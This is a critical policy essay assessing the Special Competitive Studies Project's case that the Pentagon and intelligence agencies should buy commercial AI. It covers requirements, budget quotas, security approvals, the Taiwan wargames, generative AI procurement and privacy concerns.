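# The Special Competitive Studies Project's Case for Buying Commercial AI for Defense and Intelligence

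## What SCSP is and why it says government should buy commercial AI

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a nonprofit think tank in Arlington, Virginia. It studies how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect American security and economic strength, and it publishes recommendations for Congress, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 (U.S. Congress, 2023), founded SCSP in October 2021 and chairs it. Much of its advice concerns purchasing. SCSP holds that government should, by default, buy and adapt technology that companies have already developed, and should build its own only where it must. This view can be called "commercial-first."

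SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 with Schmidt as chair. The commission closed on October 1, 2021, and four days later Schmidt launched SCSP with a statement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would carry on with Schmidt's own money. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. Unlike the commission, which had a mandate from Congress, SCSP (2021) described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of the Schmidt Innovation Fund.

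Four advisers joined Schmidt at the launch, and SCSP's *Who We Are* still listed all four in August 2026. Robert Work is a former deputy secretary of defense and was NSCAI's vice chair. Michèle Flournoy was under secretary of defense for policy, Nadia Schadlow was deputy national security adviser for strategy, and Mac Thornberry chaired the House Armed Services Committee. SCSP is modeled on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, a Cold War study that Henry Kissinger led from 1956.

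SCSP has made its case for commercial technology in these publications:

- September 2022: *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, on the whole technology competition with China.
- October 2022: two panel papers, *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* and a companion on intelligence.
- May 2023: *Offset-X*, on the military strategy of that name, which uses technology to counter China's advantages in numbers and geography.
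- April 2024: *Intelligence Innovation*, on the intelligence agencies.
- May 2024: *Vision for Competitiveness*, a broad strategy in the style of a Cold War planning document.
- September 2025: *Offset-X Evolved* (2025), by Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, a revision of the military strategy.

These are staff documents. For the first, SCSP held 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts, but the press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), says the result is not a "consensus" report. Lyons and colleagues attach a similar notice to their document, which drew on more than a hundred experts. The long lists of contributors, which include several retired generals, are evidence that SCSP consulted widely, but not that those people agree with any given recommendation.

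### Building and buying

Acquisition is the government's term for the whole process of getting a product into use, including setting requirements, finding money, awarding contracts and testing what arrives. Early in that process, officials choose between building and buying. Suppose an Army headquarters wants software that condenses hundreds of daily field reports into one page. To build it, the Army writes a specification and pays its own programmers or a contractor to develop the software. The result should fit the need, and the Army controls it, but the Army also bears the whole cost and may wait years. To buy, the Army licenses a language model that a company already sells to banks and law firms, connects it to Army data and tests it. Other customers have paid for most of the development, but the Army accepts a design made for other users and depends on the company for updates.

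Private contractors make most of the American armed forces' weapons, including aircraft and ships. The difference between building and buying is therefore who decides on the design and who pays for development. Developing a missile to a Pentagon specification counts as building, even when a defense company does the work. SCSP's complaints about slow programs are mostly about custom work of this kind.

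### The premises

Put in order, the case that SCSP spreads over its papers has four premises:

1. The most advanced technology now comes from companies and no longer from government laboratories.
2. Private investors can put far more capital into technology than the federal government can.
3. A technical lead fades quickly, so the side that updates fastest wins.
4. China joins its civilian and military technology, while ties between government, industry and universities in the United States have weakened.

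Therefore, SCSP concludes, militaries should take in most of their technology from outside and become good at fitting it together.

The premise about companies is the strongest, at least for AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all private-sector developers, train the most capable general models. But the premise concerns finished products, and government helped to fund the science behind them. Schmidt made this point at SCSP's launch, recalling that the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had helped to pay for his graduate work. A government that buys commercial products while cutting research may be relying on the results of its earlier spending. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) describes roughly that combination, with Pentagon leaders trying to bring in new technology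 faster as the administration reduces support for innovation.

In its October 2022 defense paper, SCSP says private investors can bring "far greater capital" to technology than the federal government, but it gives no figures. The claim is believable for the economy as a whole, but what the money is for matters more than the total. Investors fund a chatbot because millions of people and firms will pay for it, while hardly anyone outside a few governments will pay for a system that tracks submarines. Lyons and colleagues concede that private investors stay away until government shows, clearly and consistently, that it intends to buy. They cite aircraft for the Postal Service in the 1920s and semiconductors for the military and NASA in the 1950s as industries that public purchases helped to grow. Private capital is therefore a reason to buy commercial products where a civilian market exists,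 but government money still has to come first where there is none.

The evidence that advantages fade comes chiefly from Ukraine. Lyons and colleagues report that drone software there changes daily and drone hardware weekly, and that volunteers who receive a platoon's combat video in the evening return improved drones within 24 to 72 hours. New American weapons can take years or decades to arrive. The 2025 report calls technologies "evolving" when they have left the laboratory and already work, but are improving so quickly that a version may be obsolete within months. The main ones are sensing, AI and autonomy. The argument from speed is much weaker for battle tanks, which improve slowly. The report's claim that large AI models double their performance every few months is loosely supported, because the study it cites measures how long a task AI can complete, which is only one measure of performance.

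Ukraine's example also supports the premise better than the conclusion. By the same account, the speed came from engineers working inside fighting brigades and from hundreds of small workshops, with help from government incubators and crowdfunding. This was outside production, but it was very different from a ministry buying finished goods. Engineers and users worked closely together, which a military can arrange with its own engineers, a supplier's, or both.

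SCSP bases its premise about China on Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which uses civilian technology for the armed forces. It contrasts this policy with collaboration in the United States, which it says has suffered for twenty years. The contrast is a reason for the Pentagon to work more closely with companies, but hardly a reason to prefer buying to building, since fusion is a program of state direction, not a purchasing method. The policy also does not prove that China has an advantage, and the same paper describes China's military as rigid, with a long history of corruption and little experience of joint operations.

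### How the position hardened

SCSP did not always state its conclusion so broadly. The ninth of ten initiatives in its October 2022 defense paper is a new partnership between government, industry, universities, investors and civil society, intended partly to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of commercial technology. The paper also proposes that government build a good deal itself. SCSP wanted career fields for military software developers, data scientists and AI engineers, and it wanted front-line units to develop and deploy software for the equipment they operate. It asked DARPA to develop advanced tools for human-machine collaboration, ready for use by 2027 at the latest, and other Pentagon offices to develop teams of soldiers and machines for combat. In *A Competitiveness Agenda*, also from 2022, SCSP proposed a planning role for government, with a national process to choose the technologies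 that matter, set goals for each and combine public and private money.

Three years later, Schmidt and Bajraktari stated the general rule in the letter that opens *Offset-X Evolved*. They advised armed forces to "avoid trying to build most of their capabilities themselves" and to get better at combining what outsiders have invented. Bajraktari made the same argument that October in Manea's *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (2025), saying that the technologies that matter are already known and that the Pentagon needs to move from "inventing" to "fielding".

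ChatGPT probably explains part of the change. OpenAI released it in November 2022, a month after the defense paper, and Schmidt and Bajraktari cite it in their letter as a sign of the new era. After its release, it was hard to imagine a Pentagon laboratory producing the leading model.

SCSP's position hardened more in its headline rule than in its detailed recommendations. Schmidt and Bajraktari list the new rule among the "shared sentiments" they took from visits, exercises and conversations with officials and investors, and they give no separate evidence for it. The later recommendations in the report by Lyons and colleagues concern budget shares, production, allies and new commands, one of which would itself guide the development of new technology.

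### From buying models to buying military AI

Companies lead in general models, which is a good reason for government to buy them commercially. To extend this argument to military AI as a whole, SCSP would also have to show that commercial products work in war and that government can manage without much technical capacity of its own.

A commercial model has usually worked well for users who have a steady connection and no enemy, but it could do badly in the war with China that SCSP describes in its 2022 paper. In that war, China attacks sensors and communications in the opening hours, American units lose contact with their headquarters, and false data enters American systems to mislead soldiers or make them distrust their machines. SCSP acknowledges this, and closes the paper by calling for "significant prototyping, experimenting, and wargaming" to find out which technologies suit which operations.

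Citing a 2024 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lyons and colleagues write in the 2025 report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to find, rank and engage targets with roughly 1 percent of the usual personnel. That is a large saving in staff, but the figure doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones. The report adds that most American forces have yet to adopt such tools.

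To buy AI well, the government needs staff who can tell whether a model is good or just demonstrates well, connect it to classified data, and notice when an update has made it worse. Lyons and colleagues list slow security approval and a weak grasp of cloud systems among the barriers to better military software, but "above all" they blame the Pentagon's lack of a digitally fluent acquisition workforce. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), supports SCSP's main point that the Pentagon should use AI at scale and stop treating it as a research subject. But it warns that as the Pentagon's workforce shrinks, the department could end up with too few people for the old way of working and without the AI tools for a new one.

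SCSP would keep a fair amount inside government, with companies mostly supplying the product. Under the 2022 plan, the Pentagon would run a secure network and linked data repositories, with controls on access, and keep its own processes for testing and legal review. Lyons and colleagues add a Digital Warfare Corps, partly to retain technical people who might otherwise leave for companies, and a joint command to work out how future forces should fight and to push for the technology they need. Commanders would still set strategy and intent.

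This is a sensible division of labor, and more modest than the rule in the letter. But the people best able to judge and integrate software have generally written some, and engineers who never build anything are likely to lose the skill or quit. The 2022 plan addressed this problem through its career fields and front-line coding, while the 2025 plan relies mostly on the new Corps.

### The race with China

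SCSP sees its case as urgent because of the contest with China, and its reports treat the years from 2025 to 2030 as decisive. Lyons and colleagues begin with an imaginary war over Taiwan in 2027, which the United States loses partly because it buys and adapts too slowly.

A skeptic can object that this framing overstates the need for haste. People who believe they are in a race will accept tools that are not ready, but rivalry between two large states may have no finish line, and China may be weaker than the framing implies. If so, another year of testing would do little harm, while a faulty system could do a great deal in a crisis.

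SCSP concedes part of this in *Vision for Competitiveness*, which calls China a "deeply flawed" competitor with a property crisis, a shrinking population and an economy that may never become the world's largest. But it argues that these troubles leave Beijing's technological ambitions intact and could make China more aggressive abroad. Lyons and colleagues also argue against American restraint. They say that if the United States pulled back, deterrence would weaken, rivals would fill the gaps, threats would grow until they cost far more to defeat, and American supply chains would suffer.

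The case against restraint doesn't address the objection, because someone can support every American alliance and still want longer tests. As for the reply about China's flaws, if a strong China and a weak China are both reasons to hurry, then no news about China could ever be a reason to slow down, and the pace needs some other justification.

SCSP's own papers also contain reasons for caution. In 2022 SCSP warned that states may misread each other's red lines in cyberspace and in orbit, and that better sensors tempt each side to strike first. In 2025 Lyons and colleagues granted that keeping autonomous forces close to Chinese ones raises the risk of miscalculation, but judged that "the benefits are worth the tradeoffs". That may be true for some systems, such as software that drafts supply orders, where mistakes are easy to fix and waiting for perfect tests would be silly. But software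 that picks targets in the Taiwan Strait needs evidence of reliability before the military uses it, and a deadline of 2027 or 2030 doesn't provide that evidence.

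## How SCSP would change what the Pentagon buys and how fast

An Army headquarters that wants software to summarize its field reports can find a suitable commercial language model, but getting it into daily use is harder. Officials have to write a requirement that the product meets, find money to keep it after the trial, approve it for military networks, and accept updates as the company improves it. SCSP thinks the Pentagon is too slow at all four steps, and most of its proposals on buying address one of them.

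### Writing the requirement

A requirement is the official statement of what the military needs. Until August 2025 the services' requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), a review meant to ensure that Army, Navy and Air Force equipment would work together. Lyons and colleagues complain that JCIDS looked at individual programs, while nobody below the secretary of war was responsible for how the whole force would fight. The regional commanders who would run a war have almost no power to buy anything, while the services that do have it each prepare mainly for their own part of the fight.

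SCSP's remedy is a Joint Warfare and Innovation Command, which would decide how the services should fight together and then guide the development and purchase of what they need. SCSP wants it to have more authority than the former Joint Forces Command, whose mission, it writes, "remains unclear even in hindsight". That authority would have to come from the services, which control the budgets and have little reason to give it up. The new command could let a company sell one product to meet a need the services share, but if it didn't work, it would be one more office for the company to persuade.

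Lyons and colleagues also want the Pentagon to change its requirements. Since the 1990s it has bought equipment to last for decades, so it has favored durability and top performance. For "evolving" technologies such as drones, they would prioritize fast, cheap manufacturing and the ability to raise output in a crisis, even if that meant somewhat lower performance. They call this a production mindset, as opposed to a stockpiling one, though they would still keep stocks of critical weapons. The reasoning is sound for a drone that the enemy will shoot down or outclass within months, but it has little bearing on the headquarters' language model, since copying software costs almost nothing.

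### The valley of death

A successful trial of the model might still not lead to a purchase. Research money usually pays for prototypes, while a separate procurement account pays for equipment in quantity. If the research contract runs out before anyone has found procurement money, the product is abandoned in the gap between the two, known in the trade as the valley of death. According to Lyons and colleagues, established weapons take up most of the procurement money, startups get less than 1 percent of it, and more than 80 percent of the Pentagon's funding for drones is still in research accounts.

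SCSP proposes two budget rules, which apply to different sums. One would reserve at least 1 percent of the department's entire budget for innovation, with the share rising later. The secretary of war, working with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could spend this money on pilots and promising prototypes, even while stopgap bills are funding the government. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, puts defense appropriations for fiscal 2026 at roughly $1 trillion. One percent of that is about $10 billion, and it would be $15 billion for fiscal 2027 if Congress granted the administration's full request of $1.5 trillion.

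The other rule would make each service spend at least 20 percent of its procurement budget on evolving technologies such as sensing, AI and autonomy. Procurement covers finished equipment but not salaries, daily operations or research, so it is much smaller than the department's total budget. Still, 20 percent of procurement exceeds the $10 billion innovation fund once procurement passes $50 billion, and the services together spend well above that. The rule is therefore the larger proposal, but only the fund appears in the report's executive summary. Adding the two amounts could overstate new spending, because the fund might pay for some of the same products, and drones a service already buys would count toward its 20 percent.

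A quota also needs a strict definition of what counts toward it. A service that wanted more fighter jets could label part of their price "evolving technology" because the jets are full of sensors and software. A service that couldn't find enough good drones could buy bad ones to meet the quota. Steckler warns that extra money without changes in culture and process could push the Pentagon into immature products or back to expensive old ones. Drone makers, including Schmidt's own companies, would gain either way.

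The Pentagon's experience with Replicator supports the case for a separate innovation fund. The program was launched in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. The program had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the services' money, and the services insisted on their existing contracts. A committee from the services picked the aircraft, and two offices then managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for the munition. A fund under the secretary's control would have avoided at least the dependence on the services' money.

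### Whether steady orders bring in investors

Lyons and colleagues also intend the 20 percent rule to give investors the steady buyer they are waiting for, because research contracts are too small and too fragile to persuade them to invest. They cite the Postal Service's aircraft and early semiconductors as precedents.

In both cases the government was an early customer for something that civilians later wanted in much larger numbers. The precedents don't fit language models well, because these already have a huge civilian market and a Pentagon order changes little for investors. They don't fit exploding drones well either, because these will never have a civilian market. The makers of these drones would depend on the Pentagon indefinitely, and their investors would know that a later Congress could stop the orders.

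The precedents fit drone components best. Civilian drones also use motors, batteries and flight controllers, so an American industry that started on military orders could eventually sell to farmers and surveyors. But it would start far behind Chinese manufacturers. Steckler reports that Chinese drones hold 90 percent of the American commercial market, and cites one manufacturer's estimate that building drones without Chinese components costs a hundred times as much.

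Venture investment in defense technology has also grown without a quota. By Steckler's figures, it rose from $7 billion a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025. Some of those investors are presumably betting on future orders, and he thinks the money could dry up if returns disappoint. He also describes SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees and no known venture funding. It won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The contract came through a Pentagon program set up in 2022 to speed up purchases of innovative technology. This example is good evidence for directing procurement money to small firms, but weaker evidence that the money works by attracting investors.

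### Authorization to operate

Even with a requirement and money, the headquarters can't run the model on a military network without an authorization to operate, the security approval that all such software needs. In October 2022 SCSP accepted that these approvals protect the Pentagon's systems, but called them one of the biggest bottlenecks in getting software to troops. It relied on interviews with service members and defense technologists, which can show that people find the process maddening, but not how long it takes on average or how many attacks it prevents.

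*Offset-X* (Lynch, Lee et al., 2023) proposes three remedies for how the Pentagon approves software. The agency that runs the Pentagon's shared networks could issue approvals that any other part of the department could adopt immediately, without repeating the work. The Pentagon could vary the level of scrutiny by type of software, instead of holding everything to the strictest standard as it does now. It could also build or hire a certified platform that checks software from many suppliers.

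Shared approval would help small companies most, because they can least afford to go through the same review several times. But adoption would be voluntary, so a cautious office could still insist on its own review, and a mistake in the original approval would spread to every network that accepted it. Matching the level of scrutiny to the risk seems the safest of the three changes. A program that summarizes unclassified reports doesn't need the same examination as one connected to weapons. The headquarters would still need separate tests to find out whether the model's summaries are accurate, since these reviews cover only security.

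Faster authorization was one of five steps that SCSP proposed in 2022 for better military software. The others were a shared cloud and data architecture, career paths for military coders, freedom for tactical units to write and test their own programs, and metrics for speed, security and usefulness to users. The steps depend on one another. A sergeant's program is useless if it isn't allowed on the network, and without metrics nobody would know whether faster approval had delivered useful software. Lynch and colleagues later sensibly warned that writing programs troops can responsibly use in operations takes deep expertise, which the military would have to pay to develop.

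### Updating after delivery

Commercial software changes constantly, and a military that buys one version and keeps it for ten years loses much of the benefit. Lynch and colleagues therefore want the Pentagon to buy equipment that is "software-defined", meaning that its performance depends mostly on code, as a Tesla's does. They also want the equipment to be easy to update, able to exchange data with allied systems, and modular, so that a unit can replace one component without redesigning the rest. As an example of a useful update, they cite the one that let SpaceX's Starlink satellite service get around Russian jamming in Ukraine.

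For purchasing, they recommend several actions:

- Buy a low-cost version of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that flies with crewed fighters, in large numbers, and improve it through software instead of waiting for a perfect first model.
- Fit existing vehicles such as trucks with power, sensors and computers so that they can host AI tools. Making old vehicles drive themselves would take much longer.
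- Standardize the connections between platforms and what they carry, so that one aircraft can take many generations of sensors and weapons.
- Give units simulators and other tools for adapting their drones with data from the field, a process that typically takes months or years.
- Put commercial decision-making software on an approved list that units can use.

In Breaking Defense, Lynch and Lee proposed that before 2027 the Pentagon find existing products that fill its gaps in the Pacific and buy them at scale, while designing a more adaptable force for the years after. One candidate was a radio system, modeled on NASA's research, that would let a jammed drone reroute its signal through a satellite, a ship or a second drone.

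Rapid updates can break things. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in autonomous vehicles, in which cars trained on crash data made evasive maneuvers so violent that they caused more crashes. The THAAD missile defense system failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. A military that updates its drones every week therefore has to retest them just as often. Lynch and colleagues propose a virtual testing ground for AI systems, mainly to make up for scarce training data. They list it among the actions with medium-term effects, but it would make sense to build it first.

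### Evidence from the Taiwan wargames

SCSP's most direct evidence that existing technology could change a war comes from three games it ran in 2023 with the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *These technologies could defeat China's missile barrage and defend Taiwan* (Mitre and Bajraktari, 2023) describes the method and results. (This Bajraktari is Ylber, an SCSP adviser, not Ylli, its chief executive.) The main players were technologists from Silicon Valley, defense startups and traditional contractors, with military planners and Taiwanese representatives there to keep them realistic. The first game identified hard problems in defending Taiwan. In the second, the technologists came up with 82 solutions and cut them to 17, and in the third they explored how these might affect American operations.

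RAND then modeled the most promising solutions. In the first game, the United States had lost more than a hundred of its most advanced fighters, mostly to missiles that hit them on the ground. With the 17 solutions, American losses of these aircraft in the first five days fell by an estimated 50 percent, and Chinese fighter losses rose by about 70 percent. China lost at least two-thirds of its amphibious forces, up from about half.

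Mitre and Bajraktari say that the results rest on "a host of assumptions" and could vary widely. The biggest is that the military has the solutions in place and working, and SCSP says the Pentagon is bad at getting to that point. They also report no comparison with other uses of the money. If most of the fighters were destroyed on the ground, concrete shelters might also have saved many of them.

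Not all 17 solutions were commercial products. The "smart" sea mines needed swarming behavior that nobody had yet developed, and one communications network already belonged to the Pentagon, which only had to use it more widely. *Harnessing the Power of Private Sector Innovation to Defeat a Chinese Invasion* (Ryseff, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is RAND's report on the 17 solutions. RAND says its research reports go through rigorous peer review, but this one is not evidence from outside SCSP's circle, since Ryseff later became an SCSP director and helped write the 2025 strategy.

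The organizers of the games at least didn't decide the result in advance. The 2025 report opens with a story, which Lyons and colleagues label "strictly hypothetical", in which the United States loses a war in 2027. They chose that outcome, so the defeat isn't evidence, but some of the statistics in the story's postmortem are real and do count as evidence, including the figures on startups and drone funding. The story is also too generous to the American side in one respect, because it has thousands of drones from Replicator and its successors in place before the war.

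### The Pentagon's own changes

The Pentagon has changed much of this system. In March 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth endorsed the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for buying software in short cycles. Only 82 programs had adopted it since 2020, according to Lyons and colleagues, who worry that programs will now relabel their old practices to fit the new rules. In August 2025 the Pentagon abolished JCIDS. It also replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related products, which should prevent another split like the one over the Switchblade. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy called for an "AI-first" force and, as Steckler quotes it, for "re-imagining" how the military works instead of adding AI to existing routines.

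Much of this resembles SCSP's advice, but that is weak evidence that SCSP influenced it. The March and August changes came before the September 2025 report, and reformers had been asking for similar things for decades. Steckler cites a 2011 Army history which found that many studies of defense buying had reached the same conclusions, but that only minor improvements had followed.

The changes also have drawbacks that apply equally to SCSP's plans. JCIDS was slow, but companies could learn from it what the military wanted, and without it they may be less sure what to build. A single portfolio office now has to handle contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity, work that several teams used to share, after the department lost roughly 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025. The reorganization also doesn't make the services coordinate with one another. SCSP's joint command is meant to solve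 that last problem, but the F-35 fighter program is a discouraging precedent. One office has run the program for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, and it has still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

### What faster buying would leave in place

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, engineers and people with experience in Ukraine, and sorted the obstacles to military AI into eight groups. He used autonomous drones as his test case. The right-hand column below contains inferences from his evidence, not his own conclusions.

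| Barrier | Example or concern in Steckler's study | What faster buying would do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Expose faults sooner, but not fix them |
| Cultural inertia | The Army stuck with an aging drone for a decade | Little |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared one Switchblade purchase | A great deal |
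| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Little without Congress's agreement |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earths | Help somewhat, through steady orders |
| Testing and evaluation | Testing takes 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft | Nothing, and it may squeeze the time for tests |
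| Integration | Doctrine, training and supply chains need redesign | Little |
| Oversight | People must keep authority over the use of force | Nothing |

Only the bureaucratic barrier is mainly about buying. Faster buying wouldn't remove the cultural one, and in the case of the Army's Shadow drones it would have given units the wrong drone sooner. The Army began pairing Shadows with Apache helicopters in 2014, and it soon became clear that the combination didn't make units more effective. Some units deployed without their Shadows. The Army kept the program until 2025 because officers who persisted and reported success did well, while those with doubts had no good way to report them to their superiors.

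A fast contract doesn't guarantee fast use either. In 2012, a year after an urgent request, the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to build an unmanned helicopter, the Fire Scout. It first flew the next year, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to get rid of it. Software is easier to field. Steckler reports that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, raised the number of targets staff could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000 with image recognition, and to 5,000 after Anthropic's Claude was added. So the Pentagon can already buy commercial AI and use it to work faster. But Steckler doubts that the speed has brought strategic success in the war with Iran, where American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

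Steckler would modernize testing and oversight but not remove them, partly because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. He warns that gutting the Pentagon's capacity for testing could endanger soldiers' lives. Even without further cuts, if the Pentagon buys faster and doesn't add reviewers, each reviewer will have less time for each product.

SCSP replies that delay is dangerous too. Lyons and colleagues argue that the first hours of combat reveal faults that no peacetime test will find, and that a military afraid to fail in peacetime doesn't learn. Steckler partly agrees. He thinks troops can test cheap drones in the field and improve them quickly, as Ukraine's have, while an advanced fighter probably deserves years of evaluation. He also expects a major war to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, because everyone would want the new tools. A war wouldn't produce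 battery factories or trained units overnight. The danger of delay is therefore a strong argument for placing orders with manufacturers now and letting troops practice with what they make, but a much weaker one for cutting reviews, which the Pentagon could shorten within weeks if a war began.

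## Intelligence agencies and partnerships with frontier AI labs

American intelligence agencies once had satellite photographs and intercepted signals almost to themselves, but companies now sell both. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, a chapter of SCSP's September 2022 report, sets out what SCSP thinks should change as a result. Some companies report breaking events before the agencies do, partly because they already use AI to sort their data. SCSP therefore sees companies as leading in information as well as technology, and expects officials to take more of their questions to outsiders.

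SCSP acknowledges that companies can pick the contracts and events that suit them, so a few famous scoops don't show that they are generally faster than intelligence agencies. It also notes that the agencies warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine long before it happened, and accepts that nothing on the market replaces a source inside a foreign government.

Officials seem to want more from the intelligence agencies than they get. Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Innovation*, cite a 2023 SCSP survey in which 52 percent of respondents used open sources for their daily information and 66 percent for breaking news. Only 10 percent of policymakers thought science and technology was the subject the agencies covered best, while 29 percent said it needed major improvement. The responses on science and technology are decent evidence of a gap in coverage, but the figures on open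 sources prove little, since officials have always read newspapers.

### The 2022 remedies

Open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software, is drawn from public material such as newspapers, company filings and websites. SCSP wanted a dedicated body to collect this material and buy commercial data for the whole government. The body could be an independent agency, a nineteenth member of the Intelligence Community, or an office under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies. SCSP also described a cheaper option with no new body, in which existing analysts would use more open sources.

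SCSP preferred specialists for open-source collection because foreign governments delete pages, change addresses, and put sites behind logins that require a real name and a local phone number. An expert on Chinese politics doesn't have time to get around these barriers. SCSP called the choice of where to house the new office "secondary", which is doubtful. Earlier open-source offices declined, by SCSP's own account, and a new one without money or authority could easily do the same. In 2024 Usher and colleagues were still asking for the new office, with a public-private partnership to fill in until it existed.

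The second proposal was a Digital Experimentation and Transformation Unit. The director would sponsor it, one agency would run it, and every agency would send people. It would run pilot projects on problems the agencies share, such as vetting recruits, connecting incompatible systems, or getting one sensor to alert another automatically. Each agency would have to plan how to continue a successful project after the unit's work ended. This is a sensible answer to the intelligence version of the valley of death, though the unit would still need patience and money from Congress.

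SCSP also wanted different security rules. It says current practice keeps out many qualified people who have lived in China, and favors old technology that government has already approved over better commercial products. Security officers would have to weigh the harm of refusing a product against the danger of admitting it. That is right in principle, but SCSP offers no method for comparing, for example, the time an analyst loses every day to a slow search tool with the risk that a single compromised product could expose the names of agents.

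### Buying generative AI

Usher and colleagues wanted every agency to have generative AI tools in general use within two years, by April 2026. They recommended that an agency license a company's language model and either fine-tune it, by training it further on the agency's own data and vocabulary, or pair it with a smaller model of the agency's own. They rejected the extremes of using commercial models only for limited purposes and spending heavily to build models that match the best commercial ones.

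To speed up buying, the Special Competitive Studies Project's plan would encourage officials to use two contracting routes that avoid many of the ordinary rules, for fixed-price deals of up to $100 million. The director would use budget authority to make the CIA, the NSA and two other large agencies buy together. Because companies often don't disclose what data they trained their models on, the agencies would support independent ratings of training data. They would also agree on standards for judging AI-assisted analysis.

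SCSP's main argument for haste is that the nation that acts quickly will gain an "insurmountable first-mover advantage". This contradicts the premise in SCSP's military papers that technical leads fade quickly. If they do, an agency that starts a year late can catch up. SCSP also predicts in the same report that generative AI will spread intelligence capabilities to many more actors, which is hard to reconcile with one nation's permanent lead. The better, more modest reason to adopt these tools is that analysts have far more material than they can read.

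### The 80 percent claim

To support its case for open sources, SCSP wrote in 2022 that experts "have long estimated" that over 80 percent of the information needed for intelligence, military operations and diplomacy is public or for sale. In 2024 Usher and colleagues attributed a similar figure to former CIA directors, but theirs was the share of intelligence that comes from public sources. The two figures measure different things, since an agency could draw 80 percent of its reporting from public sources and still lack most of the information it needs.

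SCSP cites a 1969 article, a 2007 Congressional Research Service report and a 2014 book for the earlier version. For the later one, it cites a 1956 book, a 1992 speech and a 2022 article on a jobs website. It calls the number an estimate both times, and does not describe anyone counting reports or defining what counts as one piece of information. It is unclear whether anyone else has measured it. The figure has barely changed since the 1950s, before the internet and commercial satellites existed, which suggests it is a rule of thumb. Even a careful count would be a poor measure of value, since one stolen war plan may matter more than a thousand press articles.

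### Americans' privacy and foreign spies

Commercially available information can include the location records that phone apps collect. An agency that would need a court order to demand such records from a phone company may be able to buy similar ones from a data broker. Bulk purchases also include records about Americans who aren't suspected of anything, and a language model makes it much easier to combine scattered records into a profile of one person.

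SCSP acknowledged in 2022 that purchased data can include information about Americans. It proposed that the new open-source body manage purchases so that each agency receives only the data it is allowed to have. This would help prevent careless mistakes, but it would not address the main objection, which is that the law may allow agencies to have too much.

Usher and colleagues treat privacy mainly as an obstacle to adoption. Language models learn from internet text that contains personal details, and strict rules could stop agencies from using them at all. Adversaries might even plant private data in models to make them off limits. Usher and colleagues suggest exempting the models from limits on personal data, or arranging for another agency with the necessary authority to manage them. An exemption for details buried in training data is fairly easy to defend. But they also want the agencies'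 AI rules to include exemptions for "using private data on U.S. citizens", within guidelines from the intelligence director's civil liberties office. These exemptions are much broader, and their effect would depend almost entirely on the guidelines.

The counterintelligence objection is that every commercial product gives foreign spies another way into agencies' systems. SCSP's own notes cite the attacks on ASUS and SolarWinds, in which hackers reached customers through a supplier's software. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that commercial models have a further weakness, because adversaries can extract the logic of the public models underlying the Pentagon's systems without breaching those systems.

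SCSP replies that agencies can't avoid risk, and that trying to do so cuts them off from the people and tools they need. Usher and colleagues also propose a team of analysts to work out how China might undermine American use of language models. The team would be worth having, provided someone had the power to stop a purchase when the analysts found a serious problem.

### What SCSP asks of the labs and the government

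SCSP states its positions on frontier labs in the 2024 intelligence report and two January 2025 memos: *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, which covers AI with broadly human-level abilities, and *AI Governance*.

SCSP's 2024 advice to fine-tune commercial models on the agencies' data implies running them on classified networks, where much of that data is stored. SCSP takes no position in either memo on putting the labs' models there. In the AGI memo, it instead proposes a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge, to give government ready access to advanced AI.

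Neither memo proposes joint testing by the labs and the government. In the governance memo, SCSP asks for "minimalist" regulation aimed only at highly consequential uses. The government has since gone further than that. Executive order 14409 sets up a classified government assessment of frontier AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

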